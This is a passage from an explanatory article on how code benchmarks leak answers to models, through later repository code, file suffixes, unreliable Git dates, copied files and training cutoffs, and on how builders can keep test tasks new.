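They then ran SpecAgent on both the cleaned and the original repositories, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent that writes the notes and two Qwen3 models completing the functions. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-Coder as the agent. The last column follows from the percentages and the 980 problems:

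| Agent that writes the notes | Model that completes the function | Cleaned repository | Original repository | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | 27.86% | 30.92% | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.96% | 34.29% | 62 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-8B | 20.20% | 24.08% | 38 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.69% | 27.14% | 24 |

As percentages of the inflated score, the measure HumanEvo uses, these falls are 9% to 18%, near the bottom of HumanEvo's range. The studies used different models and tasks, so the difference between their results has no single explanation. But Ma and colleagues' cleaned repositories keep nearly all the later code unrelated to the target, so general project growth can't explain their gap, although it might explain part of HumanEvo's.

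The comparison may measure more than leakage. In the original repositories, SpecAgent ran under the same conditions as ordinary search programs, which receive the target function's name, inputs and description as their query. In the cleaned repositories, it had to write its notes without knowing the target function. If SpecAgent did receive the query in the original repositories, some of the gain came from knowing what to look for rather than from the later files.

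Ordinary search programs helped the models little when searching the same original repositories. BM25, a standard method that ranks text by the words it shares with a query, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.22% with no other files to 17.55%, a gain of 13 problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained five problems. These gains include legitimate help from older code as well as any help from leaked hints. A search program that compares snippets by meaning slightly lowered both models' scores. The repositories contained the callers and tests, but these programs either missed them or returned them among too much irrelevant code.

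Leakage can distort comparisons between methods as well as raise their scores. Ma and colleagues report that SpecAgent beats the best search program by about 10 points with Qwen3-8B and 9 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though SpecAgent worked from the cleaned repositories while the search programs had the originals. If both had used the originals, the lead would have been 13 and 15 points. The lead would have grown partly because the agent is better at exploiting clues leaked from later code, which a programmer would never have.

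### Why an edited repository is not an old one

Cleaned repositories can still contain some of the deleted code's logic, as the seaborn example shows. After deleting `color_palette`, the removal agent had to keep the file that called it working, so it added a replacement called `_process_palette` to that file. The replacement repeats much of the deleted function's opening logic. It uses the current colours if the caller names no palette, works out the number of colours from the length of a list, and treats a palette name differently from a list.

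This replacement seems to leak information, although Ma and colleagues present it as a way to keep the code running without doing so. An agent that reads the file can find part of the answer under another name. The second agent wouldn't reliably catch this, because its scoring instructions focus on whether the target's definition and calls to it remain. If such replacements are common, the scores on the cleaned repositories are too high, and the effect of leakage is larger than the table suggests.

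SpecAgent's guesses give another reason to doubt that these scores are free of leakage. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent and no guesses among the 12 notes, Qwen3-8B solved 20.92% of the problems. Replacing one note about existing code with a guess raised this to 27.76%, or 67 more problems, even though the agent had not been told which function was missing. Some functions are easy to predict from the rest of the file. But the agent may also have remembered these popular projects from its training, or found traces that the cleaning had missed.

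Restoring the parent snapshot avoids invented code, because the project's developers actually had every file in it. It also removes later code that merely resembles the target, such as the Django function from 2022, and brings back useful code that has since disappeared. An agent that edits a finished repository looks for code that refers to the target, so it misses code that only resembles the target, and it cannot restore what developers deleted years ago unless it consults the history.

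A benchmark builder can use the artificial method when a project's history is missing, and can keep a test environment that already works. The method also comes closer to isolating one cause, since most of the repository stays the same. It is therefore useful for studying how leakage works, but is a poorer basis for claims about how well a model would have done in the past. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that results from artificial states may differ from those in real use, and they call for more realistic benchmarks.

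A stronger experiment would use both methods on the same tasks, testing each model with the latest version, the latest version minus everything that refers to the target, and the parent snapshot. The gap between the first two scores would measure the effect of direct references, and the gap between the last two that of everything else that changed, including useful code that disappeared.

### Code below the gap

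Code written later can also be in the same file as the target, and a snapshot of the parent commit doesn't remove it there. In fill-in-the-middle tasks, such as those in the JetBrains and Mistral AI competition, this code is in the suffix, the part of the file below the gap.

Suppose the target line in the library project's `fine_due` stores its result in the variable `fine`, and the next line is `return round(fine, 2)`. The suffix then reveals the variable's name and that it holds a number. A model that called the variable `amount` would fail under exact match.

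Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CARET*, show how much information the suffix (the code below the gap) can contain, although they use it to improve completions rather than treat it as a leak. A small model first writes ten versions of a missing line, using only the code above the gap and snippets from other files. For each distinct version, a model then calculates how probable the suffix would be if that version were correct. The method chooses a version by combining this probability with the number of times the version occurred. When most of the ten versions agree, it skips the calculation and takes the most common one.

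In one example, the most common version was `get_by_id(1)`, but the original line was `get_by_id(order1.id)`. The method chose the correct version because it better fit the code below the gap, which referred to `order1.id`.

Without the suffix, the method has to rely on the votes alone. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, this lowered the exact-match rate on three sets of Python tasks:

- On CrossCodeEval, with 2,124 missing lines, it fell from 33.99% to 31.83%.
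- On RepoEval-Line, with 1,600 missing lines, it fell from 41.75% to 34.94%.
- On RepoEval-API, with 687 missing calls to functions in the project, it fell from 43.52% to 37.26%.

The two larger falls are about the same size, in percentage points, as the biggest gap that Ma and colleagues found. Most of the clues are close to the target. When Wang and colleagues gave the method only 32 tokens of the suffix, it lost just 1.37 points on CrossCodeEval and 1.02 on RepoEval-API. The suffix also helped when they provided no snippets from other files. In that test, choosing among the ten versions with the suffix scored 27.66% on RepoEval-API, compared with 24.60% for a simple vote.

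These figures don't measure leakage directly, because some of the code below a gap may already have existed when the programmer wrote the missing lines. Someone who corrects a line in the middle of an old file can see everything below it. A fair benchmark would include that code and leave out any lines that depend on the answer. Wang and colleagues did not compare the finished files with earlier versions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from each kind of code. Their models never read the suffix while writing, so a model that receives it in the prompt, as in an ordinary fill-in-the-middle task, might gain a different amount.

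The history of the file can partly solve the problem. If a commit edits an existing file, a benchmark builder can keep only the suffix lines that were already in the parent version. If the commit adds a new file, there is no earlier version, and the safest choice is to leave out the suffix, as Long Code Arena does. This may remove too much, since programmers don't always write a file from top to bottom. Some of the suffix may have been written before the target, but the commit doesn't record the order, so a builder can't separate those lines from code that could only be written afterwards.

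The same applies to functions. Ma and colleagues gave the completing model up to 10,000 tokens of code from below the target in both conditions. If that code included a caller of the target, the model could have seen it even when the agent could not. Any help from the code below the target counts toward both scores, so the gap between them reflects only what the agent learned from the repository.

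### What to expect from stronger models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025. Even Wang and colleagues, who published in October 2026, used open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most seven billion parameters. The measured gaps may therefore not carry over directly to the much more capable models of late 2026.

A stronger model could gain less from later code because it can solve more tasks without hints, or gain more because it is better at finding a distant caller and working out what the caller implies. Ma and colleagues' results show no clear trend. With notes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the larger Qwen3 model gained about twice as many problems from the later code as the smaller one. With notes from Qwen3-Coder, the larger model gained fewer than the smaller one.

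The higher a model's clean score, the less leakage can inflate it. A model that solves 90% of tasks with a clean context can gain at most 10 points from leakage, an overstatement of 11%. HumanEvo's largest effect, an overstatement of 157%, is impossible with a clean score above 39%. But a small gap between high scores can still be important. If two models solve 90% and 94% of the tasks, a leak that lets only the second solve four more tasks in a hundred would account for its entire lead.

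## Can commit dates be trusted?

Restoring the parent commit keeps later files out of the context, but only the target's date can show that a model didn't train on the target. Git takes this date from the committing computer's clock or from the user, and doesn't verify it. Most dates are roughly right, but even a correct date only records when someone committed the code to one project. The code may be much older, which is a larger problem for benchmarks than wrong dates.

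### Two dates for every commit

Each commit has an author date and a committer date. According to Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, the author is the person who originally wrote the work, and the committer is the person who last applied it. If a volunteer emails a change to a project in March and a maintainer adds it in May, the author date is in March and the committer date in May. The two dates are usually identical, as Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2022), in *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data*, point out, but they diverge when someone reworks existing commits:

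| Operation | What it does | Author date | Committer date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending | Replaces a commit with a corrected one | Normally kept | New |
| Rebasing | Rebuilds a series of commits on a different parent | Normally kept | New |
| Cherry-picking | Copies one commit to another branch | Normally kept | New |
| Squashing | Combines several commits into one | One date replaces several | New |
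| Importing | Converts a history from another system | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool |

The rebase command also has an option that overwrites committer dates with author dates. Sixt (2024) warns in *How dangerous is --committer-date-is-author-date these days?* that author dates are often out of order after developers rearrange commits, and that the option then puts the committer dates out of order too.

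A benchmark builder must therefore choose which date to filter by. `git log` shows the author date by default, but its date filters use the committer date. Suppose the developer of the library project rebased her work on 10 January 2022. The commit that added `loans.py` would keep its author date of 3 December 2021 but get a committer date in January. A filter for commits after 1 January 2022 would accept the file as test code, even though it had been public since December.

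Flint and colleagues recommend the committer date for most research because it should never be earlier than the parent commit's. That suits studies that need commits in the right order. A benchmark builder who wants code the model hasn't seen is safer requiring both the author date and the committer date to fall after the model's training cutoff.

### How often the dates are impossible

Flint and colleagues checked about 54 million commits. Three of their collections contain Git projects from GitHub, written in Java, Kotlin and Python. The fourth contains projects from the older site SourceForge that used Subversion, an earlier version-control system. They looked for dates before November 1990, when the still older system CVS first appeared, for dates later than the collection itself, and for commits dated earlier than a parent. Their counts add up as follows:

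| | Commits | Before November 1990 | Earlier than a parent | In the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion projects | 15.1 million | 46,266 | 65,238 | 75 |
| Git projects | 39.7 million | 3,638 | 28,509 | 15 |

The study found almost 50,000 implausibly old commits, or 0.09% of the total, and over 80,000 commits dated earlier than one of their parents. Most commits of both kinds come from the Subversion projects. In the Git projects, about 0.009% of commits are implausibly old and about 0.07% are dated earlier than a parent.

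Conversion tools caused many of the errors. Nearly all the implausibly old Java commits are dated 1 January 1970, the zero point of many computer clocks, which often appears when a date is missing. Of the old Git commits whose messages the researchers could retrieve, 90% showed traces of git-svn, a program that connects Git to Subversion. Some commits dated earlier than a parent also showed traces of git-svn, a similar bridge to Mercurial, the review system Gerrit, or a Google tool that synchronises internal and public copies of a project.

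Wrong clocks also made some commits look older than their parents. If a developer commits from a laptop whose clock runs an hour fast, then edits a file on GitHub's website less than an hour later, the second commit gets GitHub's correct time and looks older than the first.

These checks find only impossible dates. A commit made in 2021 but dated 2023 passes if its neighbours have similar dates, so the true error rate is higher than the measured rate by an unknown amount.

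### Which errors do harm

Under an "after this date" rule, a date that is too early only excludes a usable task, so the 1970 dates are harmless here. They would be a problem in a split like Nie and colleagues', where dates also select the training data, because a new function with an old date could end up in the training set.

If a commit's date is too late, a benchmark can include code that the model has already seen. The Java collection contained 11 commits dated 2025, 2027 and 2037, although it was complete by 2019. A benchmark that accepts code from 2025 onwards would treat some of these commits as new.

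When a commit is dated earlier than its parent, either date may be wrong. The gaps are usually short, with a median of about 3 hours in the Kotlin projects, 8 in the Java projects and 11 in the Python projects. In each collection, at least three quarters were under four days. Leaving a week between the training cutoff and the first accepted commit would avoid most errors of this size.

Flint and colleagues advise researchers to drop commits with a zero or negative timestamp and to consider dropping projects that have the git-svn mark. For commits dated earlier than a parent, they suggest removing the commits themselves, removing the worst projects, or discarding everything before 2014. They report that the 2014 cutoff removes 97.73% of bad commits, but this figure may be too favourable because the Java data was collected in 2015 and so has few commits of any kind from after 2014. Choosing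 popular projects is not a reliable substitute for filtering, since Scrapy, a Python project with over 41,000 stars, still had 17 bad commits.

### Why the parent snapshot survives a wrong clock

A builder finds the parent snapshot through the link between commits, so wrong dates don't affect it. They can affect the context if the builder chooses it by date instead, such as by taking the library project's last commit before 8 March 2022. One wrong clock could then put a later file into the context or leave an earlier one out.

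Rewritten history is a more serious problem for the parent snapshot. Bird, Rigby and colleagues explain in *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* that a repository's owner can reorder, remove or combine commits by rebasing. Git then creates new commits with new identifiers. Their parent links record the order the owner chose, which may differ from the order in which the code was written.

Suppose the library's developer reorders her commits, moving the one with `test_fines.py` ahead of the one with `fines.py`. The parent snapshot of `fines.py` now contains the test that reveals the ten-day fine. The parent link is correct, but the context includes code written after the target. A benchmark builder can catch many such cases by searching the parent snapshot for the target's name.

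In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of rewriting happens in public repositories. They used Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly visits public repositories and keeps what it finds, even if the owner later removes it. They compared successive visits to 111 million repositories and found rewritten history in 1.22 million (1.1%). The true number is higher because the archive misses commits that appear and disappear between visits.

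The rate was 0.3% for repositories with at most one star and over 3% for those with at least 100, which benchmark builders tend to choose. In these popular repositories, 56% of the alterations were on pull-request branches and only 1.8% on main branches. The main branch is therefore fairly stable once published, although it also receives commits that developers rearranged beforehand. When a rewrite changed a commit's metadata but not its files, the committer date changed most often, in about 74% of cases.

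Rewriting commit history can also make a benchmark impossible to reproduce. If its publishers list only commit identifiers, those commits may later disappear from the repository. Long Code Arena avoids this by storing the snapshots themselves.

### Old code with a new date

Bird and colleagues explain that a commit stays on the developer's computer until she sends it to another repository or someone fetches it. Code can therefore become public long after its commit date. This is mostly harmless for a date filter, because the delay makes the code look older than it is to the public.

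The opposite case, in which old code gets a new date, does harm. A developer may copy a file from another project, move code out of an older repository, port a function from another programming language, or vendor a library (store its source code inside her own project). If she commits the result in the usual way, Git records the current date as both author date and committer date, however long the original has been public.

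Copying files between projects is common. Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, traced about 15.7 billion file versions through 108 million public projects. Of these versions, 6.9% appeared in more than one project, and 80% of projects contained at least one copy. Within two years of being created, 3.0% of Kotlin file versions had been copied, compared with 6.4% for Python and 15.2% for C.

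The same counts also give the figure a benchmark builder needs, the share of files new to a project that already existed elsewhere. Each of the 15.7 billion versions had one original project, and the researchers found another 23.9 billion appearances in other projects. So about 60% of the time, a file version new to a project was a copy. The counts include images, generated files and many tiny projects, so the share among a benchmark's candidate files may be much lower. But the method detects only exact copies of whole files, so a copy with one changed character counts as original.

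The age of the copies determines how long a builder would have to wait after a training cutoff. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) sampled 0.1% of commits in the same collection of public code and found 690,500 copying events. The copied material had a median age of 155 days, and in 38.5% of events it was more than a year old. If a developer commits a copy 155 days after a model's cutoff, there is about an even chance that the original was public before the cutoff. Even after a full year, more than a third of copies would have an original from before the cutoff. These ages are minimum estimates, because any edit to a file makes it count as new.

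Benchmark builders can't rely on developers to declare copied code. Developers left a usable pointer to the source in only 4.3% of copying events, and in only about 10% of those involving vendored libraries. Excluding the folders where projects usually keep vendored libraries is easy, but it would miss most copies because vendoring accounts for just 7% of the events.

A weak date rule makes the problem worse. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the 1,783 test files for *MHRC-Bench*, a code-completion benchmark for chip-design languages, from repositories "updated after 2022". A repository from 2010 meets this condition if someone fixed a typo in 2023, and all its old files then qualify. The team removed common vendor folders and exact copies of repositories. They also compared the test examples with their own training set, but that check doesn't cover other developers' training data. They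 acknowledge that they can't rule out earlier exposure.

### Better evidence of first publication

Several other records can help a builder establish when code first became public:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pull-request or push record kept by the host | The host had received the code by that time, even if the developer's clock was wrong | That the code wasn't already public elsewhere |
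| Visit by an archive | The file was public by the date of the visit | How long it had been public before |
| Search for exact copies | An identical file existed earlier | Whether edited copies existed |
| Search for near-duplicates | Similar code existed earlier, including edited copies | Whether the code is a port from another language, or came from a project missing from the search |

GitHub sets the dates of pull requests itself, and GH Archive, which He and colleagues used, keeps a public record of activity on the site. Choosing tasks from pull requests may also reduce the number of old copies. In He and colleagues' sample, copies linked to a pull request had a median age of 2 days, compared with 175 days for the rest, but this is only a correlation, and fewer than 5% of the copies were linked to a pull request.

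Archive visits are most useful for proving that code is old. If Software Heritage archived a file before the cutoff, the builder should reject it. If it first archived the file after the cutoff, the file may still have been public for years, because visits can be rare. Rapaport and colleagues had to exclude 199 million of the more than 310 million repositories and packages in the archive's August 2024 data because they had fewer than two visits. When a file is missing at one visit and present at the next, the two visits narrow down when it appeared, but only in that repository.

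The archive can also be searched across projects, since it stores each distinct file once. In *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019) developed a way to track where and when each file had been observed, when the archive held four billion files. A benchmark builder should use the dates of the archive's visits for these searches where possible, because commit dates can be wrong. When He and colleagues checked 502 of their attempts to identify a copy's source, 11 were wrong because a faulty date made a copy look older than its original.

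Near-duplicate search finds more matches but takes more computation. Jahanshahi and colleagues considered it impractical for their study, since comparing every pair among 16 billion files would take over 10^20 comparisons. A benchmark builder comparing 1,000 targets with the same files needs only 16 trillion, and an index that first finds files with shared fragments can reduce this further. The builder doesn't need to know whether a match is a copy or a coincidence, because a model trained on the older file would have seen the answer either way. The absence of a match is weaker evidence, since a model's training data may include code that the searched collection lacks.

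## Is code committed after a model's training cutoff new to the model?

Code that first became public after the end of a model's training data can't have been in that data, unless the developer had private access to it. A benchmark builder knows neither date exactly. The end of the training data is often harder to establish, because the builder has to rely on what the developer reports. Even a correct date doesn't help with newer models trained on the same code.

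### What models recall about well-known repositories

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a repository's name and the text of an issue, and asked them to name a file that the real fix changed. The models succeeded on 60% to 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, the range was 46% to 56%, although the paper's abstract gives the upper figure as 53%. About a quarter of the issues in both groups mention the file. Excluding those issues, the models succeeded on 50% to 70% in SWE-bench Verified and 31% to 47% in the other projects.

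The other projects are famous too, so general familiarity with popular code doesn't explain the gap. Liang and colleagues also collected 217 more recent issues from the SWE-bench projects. On these, the models scored 43% to 59%, about the same as on the outside projects and lower than on the published tasks. Recall of the published tasks would explain this, but newer issues may also be harder to locate, for instance because they concern recently added files.

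In a more direct test, eight models saw only the code just above each passage that a fix had changed. On 12% to 32% of the Verified tasks, they wrote at least one of the changed passages exactly as the developer had. Some passages may be short enough to guess, but the models had no description of the bug.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name every file that a fix changed. Given only the issue text, the two models succeeded on 65% and 63% of the Verified tasks, but on only 17% and 19% of the January 2025 tasks in SWE-rebench, a similar benchmark that keeps adding new issues. Part of this gap probably comes from fixes that change several files, which are harder to name in full. The gap disappeared when the models also received a list of the project's files and had to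 name only one correct file. They then scored 84% and 82% on Verified, and 87% and 82% on the January tasks. Much of their advantage on Verified therefore came from knowing file names that the prompt did not contain.

Knowing the names also helps agents that can read the repository. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* disguised the projects in Verified by renaming files, classes and functions, reordering code and rewriting passages without changing what they do. These changes lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest individual effect. But renaming can also make code harder to understand. For example, one of the new names for Django's `QuerySet` is `LedgerSuite`.

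GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 SWE-rebench tasks newer than the model, both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but only weakly. If the model had lost the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer disguised tasks, and chance could easily hide a loss that small.

All these studies infer exposure from a model's behaviour, but Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) examined the training data itself in *LessLeak-Bench*. They compared 83 benchmarks with the public data used to train StarCoder, an open code model from 2023. A program flagged similar pairs, and experienced programmers then judged which were real duplicates. They confirmed duplicates for 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (10.6%) and 8.7% of those in the full SWE-bench. The average share of duplicated tasks was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for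 C and C++.

These figures are probably too low for tasks from repositories. The program flagged a pair only if the two texts shared at least 70% of their two-word sequences, and a short function and the long file that contains it would rarely share that many. StarCoder's training data also dates from 2022 or earlier, so later training data may contain more of these tasks.

Exposure also has different effects on different models. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), models had to rebuild 186 public repositories from written specifications. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks on which more than half of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original. Eight other models never had that much overlap. Even this much overlap did not guarantee a working project, so a benchmark builder can't correct a score by subtracting the tasks that a model seems to remember.

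A benchmark builder also can't reliably detect which tasks a model has seen. The best method in *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) judges exposure from a model's behaviour. On average across eight sets of tasks, about a third of the tasks it flagged had not been leaked (precision 0.67), and it missed about a third of those that had (recall 0.65). Dates are also imperfect, but a builder can use them to exclude exposed tasks without having to detect exposure.

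### The eligibility rule

A target is eligible as a test for a model if the target and any near copies first became public anywhere after the date of the latest data the developer used at any stage of the model's training. If either date is uncertain, the benchmark builder should use the earliest plausible date for the target's release and the latest plausible date for the training data.

The rule applies to one task and one model at a time. Suppose the developer in the library project published `fines.py` on 8 March 2022, the day she committed it. The file is eligible for a model with training data up to January 2022, but not for one with data up to September 2022. A fair comparison of the two models needs tasks published after September 2022. Otherwise the second model may have seen answers that the first could not have seen.

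In issue repair, the code for a fix often becomes public before the maintainers accept it. It becomes public when a developer opens the pull request, or earlier if someone posts a patch in the discussion. If a developer proposes a fix in January and the maintainers merge it in March, a model with training data up to February may have trained on it.

A task that fails the rule may not have been in the model's training data, since no model developer trains on all public code. Even when a task passes, the training data may include much of the project's earlier code. That is usually acceptable, because the programmer who wrote the target knew that earlier code too.

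### Which date a benchmark records

Builders rarely know P, so they use a date that they can look up. The choice matters because some of these dates describe the target and others only describe the project around it:

| Date | Benchmark that uses or records it | What it shows if it falls after the cutoff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the repository | RepoBench | All its files entered this repository after the cutoff | Excludes established projects |
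| First commit of the file | Long Code Arena, ComplexCodeEval | The file entered the project after the cutoff | Excludes new functions in old files |
| Last change to the function | ComplexCodeEval | Someone edited the function after the cutoff | Most of the function may be older |
| Last update of the repository | MHRC-Bench | Something in the project changed after the cutoff | The target may be years old |

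Copied code and false commit dates can mislead a builder in every row.

RepoBench has the strictest rule of the four. Liu and colleagues took their test code only from repositories created after 9 February and before 3 August 2023 and excluded forks, which left 1,075 Python and 594 Java repositories. They chose the February date because they took it to be the newest cutoff of The Stack, the public code collection used to train StarCoder. However, *The Stack*, a page by BigCode, the project that published the collection, gives that date as the deadline for developers to request removal of their code from version 1.2. According to Zhou and colleagues, the code dates from 2015 to 2022. The mistake is harmless here because it makes the rule stricter than necessary. If the deadline had fallen before the last code was collected, the same mistake would have let in code old enough to be in The Stack.

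In *ComplexCodeEval*, Feng, Chong and colleagues (2024) recorded several dates for each of 11,081 Java and Python functions so that users could choose tasks to suit a particular model. They first considered using only the repository's creation date, but found it a poor guide to the age of the functions. One example function is in a file that first appeared in March 2024, in a repository created in June 2022. Filtering by the repository's creation date would exclude this function for a model trained on data up to 2023, even though the file is newer than that data.

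The date of a function's last change has the opposite problem, since even a small edit makes an old function count as new. A benchmark builder who wants to include functions from older files should look for the first commit that contains the function in roughly its present form.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether models do better on code from before their cutoffs. They divided the functions by the date of their file's first commit and scored the models' answers with CodeBLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely code matches the original in text, structure and data flow. The average score was 1.22 points higher on the older Java code and 3.10 points higher on the older Python code. These differences are modest compared with the averages in their basic test on new code, which were about 29 for Java and 25 for Python. The differences may partly reflect how difficult the older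 and newer code was.

### Why the cutoff is uncertain

Published cutoffs sometimes conflict, even for open models. Feng and colleagues list 1 January 2023 for DeepSeek-Coder, while Zhou and colleagues report that its developers collected GitHub data up to February 2023. A benchmark builder who relied on the first date would include several weeks of code that the model may have seen.

A cutoff can also be the date of the text a model predicts best, which may be older than its newest training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They measured which version each model predicted best and called its date the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, an older public text collection, this was March 2020, which matches the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama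 model had trained on a copy from March 2023, yet it best predicted versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced this mismatch to new web crawls, which still contained many old copies of pages, and to deduplication programs, which missed slightly different versions.

The models in that study are now old, but the distinction still matters. The effective cutoff is useful to someone who wants current facts from a model, but a benchmark builder should ignore it, because even a single copy of the answer in the training data may be enough to contaminate the test. RedPajama's effective cutoff would make it seem safe to test on text from 2021, although its training data ran to 2023. For the same reason, a builder should use the "training data cutoff" when a developer also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff". If a developer gives only a "knowledge cutoff", it may be unclear which of the two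 the developer means.

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large collection of text and code, then post-train it on selected examples, which for code models often include programming tasks with tests. If the published cutoff covers only pre-training, post-training may have included newer tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives evidence that test material can enter a model between versions. The researchers ran two models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for agents, and checked whether they stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions mention none. The researchers treat this as a sign of leakage in post-training.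 An automatic judge made the counts, so individual cases may be wrong.

If a developer gives no cutoff, the benchmark builder can use the model's release date instead, since a fixed model can't contain data from after its release. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* used this rule to choose its new tasks. The rule excludes some usable code, but often not much. Prathifkumar and colleagues report that Claude 4 had a cutoff of March 2025 and came out in May 2025, so using the release date would exclude about two months of usable tasks. If the developer keeps updating a hosted model under the same name, the builder needs the release date of the version that was tested.

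If someone else trains a model further, T becomes the later of the original developer's date and the date of the added data. Zhou and colleagues point out that several models build on StarCoder and so inherit its exposure.

Even the release date can't rule out leakage if the AI developer obtained the code before it became public. A company might license its private repositories to an AI developer and publish them a year later. A programmer might paste unfinished code into an assistant whose developer trains on conversations. In both cases P is later than T, but the model was trained on the target. The rule therefore assumes that the developer trained only on material that was already public, which outsiders can't check. The risk is lower for code from projects developed in the open.

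### How the training guard expires

The target files in Long Code Arena date from 2022 and 2023. The following table applies the eligibility rule to them. Feng and colleagues list the first three cutoffs, and the other two come from the developers:

| Model | Training cutoff | Files from 2022 | Files from 2023 | Later files absent from the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 October 2021 | eligible | eligible | yes |
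| CodeLlama | 1 January 2023 | not eligible | eligible | yes |
| StarCoder2 | 14 September 2023 | not eligible | eligible only from mid-September | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | not eligible | not eligible | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | not eligible | not eligible | yes |

The benchmark's start date of 1 January 2022 was too early for its baseline model, CodeLlama, which could have trained on any of the files from 2022. None of the 934 files is eligible for models with 2026 cutoffs, even with corrected dates.

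The last column stays the same because the parent snapshot doesn't depend on the model. Long Code Arena can therefore still measure how much a 2026 model gains from the project's earlier files, although the gain may be smaller if the model has memorized the target. It can no longer measure how well such a model completes code that is new to it.

One example of this expiry is The Stack v3, a copy of public GitHub code that Hugging Face released in 2026 for anyone to use for training. The crawl covered 224 million repositories and finished on 7 August 2025, so it is newer than every task in RepoBench and Long Code Arena. It took only the latest version of each project's main branch. A target file is probably in the full collection if it was still in its project on that day, but if developers had rewritten the file by then, only the new version would be included.

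The Stack v3 is public, so a benchmark builder can search it for each target instead of relying on dates. If a target appears there, any model trained on that part of the collection could have seen the answer. A model whose developer also used other data could have seen the answer even if the search finds no match.

### Keeping the tasks new

The usual remedy is a rolling window, in which benchmark builders keep adding recent tasks and test each model only on tasks newer than that model's training cutoff. This takes continuous work, and some projects don't keep it up.

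RepoBench's builders meant it to be a live benchmark, and Feng and colleagues likewise planned to update ComplexCodeEval every six months. Hugging Face's *RepoBench v1.1 (Python)* describes a second RepoBench release with code from 6 October to 31 December 2023. RepoBench's builders also compared its files with The Stack v2 and removed duplicates, which catches some copied code that a date filter would miss. But Hugging Face's *repobench_java_v1.1* shows that by September 2025 the Java data had not changed for over a year. By then, The Stack v3's crawl had passed the end of the second release's date range.

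Live benchmarks for issue repair have made more progress. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench still add recent issues. SWE-rebench had 109 tasks in its January 2025 window, 50 in September 2025 and 110 in March 2026. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes such benchmarks as limited in size and in the types of issue they cover. The March 2026 tasks are newer than the stated cutoffs of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model trained on data up to summer 2026 would need a later window.

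SWE-bench Verified, a fixed benchmark, has lost much of its value for comparing the best models. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reports that the leading system had reached 97% on it by 1 September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using it that February, calling it "increasingly contaminated".

To renew a benchmark, the builder must repeat the whole construction for every window and discard most of the candidates. Zheng and colleagues, for example, kept only 400 of more than 10,000 pull requests. New windows may also be easier or harder than old ones, so a model's score from March can't be compared directly with another model's score from September. A fair comparison requires running both models on the same new tasks, and the older model may no longer be available.

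Another option is a private test set made from unpublished code. As long as the code stays private, the benchmark's builder doesn't need a cutoff date, and the set remains usable after a model developer crawls GitHub again. But outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or the tests are correct. The set can also leak through use, because testing a hosted model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the tasks, but the builder usually can't verify that the developer complies.

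A benchmark builder can also change old tasks, as with the disguised repositories and MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the changed tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Changed tasks take less work to make than new ones, but they may also be harder than the originals. A model that remembers the original may still have an advantage, because much of the solution is the same.

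### How much a small window can show

A rolling window keeps only recent tasks, so it's usually small. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% interval around its score is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 100 tasks and a score of 50%, the square root is 0.05. The interval therefore extends 9.8 points either way, from about 40% to 60%. A larger window narrows it slowly, because halving the interval takes four times as many tasks:

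| Tasks | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 13.9 points |
| 100 | ± 9.8 points |
| 385 | ± 5.0 points |
| 500 | ± 4.4 points |
| 1,067 | ± 3.0 points |

At 110 tasks a month, a builder would need three and a half months to reach an interval of 5 points and almost ten months to reach 3. At 50 tasks a month, the same intervals would take nearly eight months and 21 months. A developer may release a newer model in that time, making the oldest tasks in the window ineligible for testing it. The builder therefore has to choose between a precise score and a window that can still be used to test newer models.

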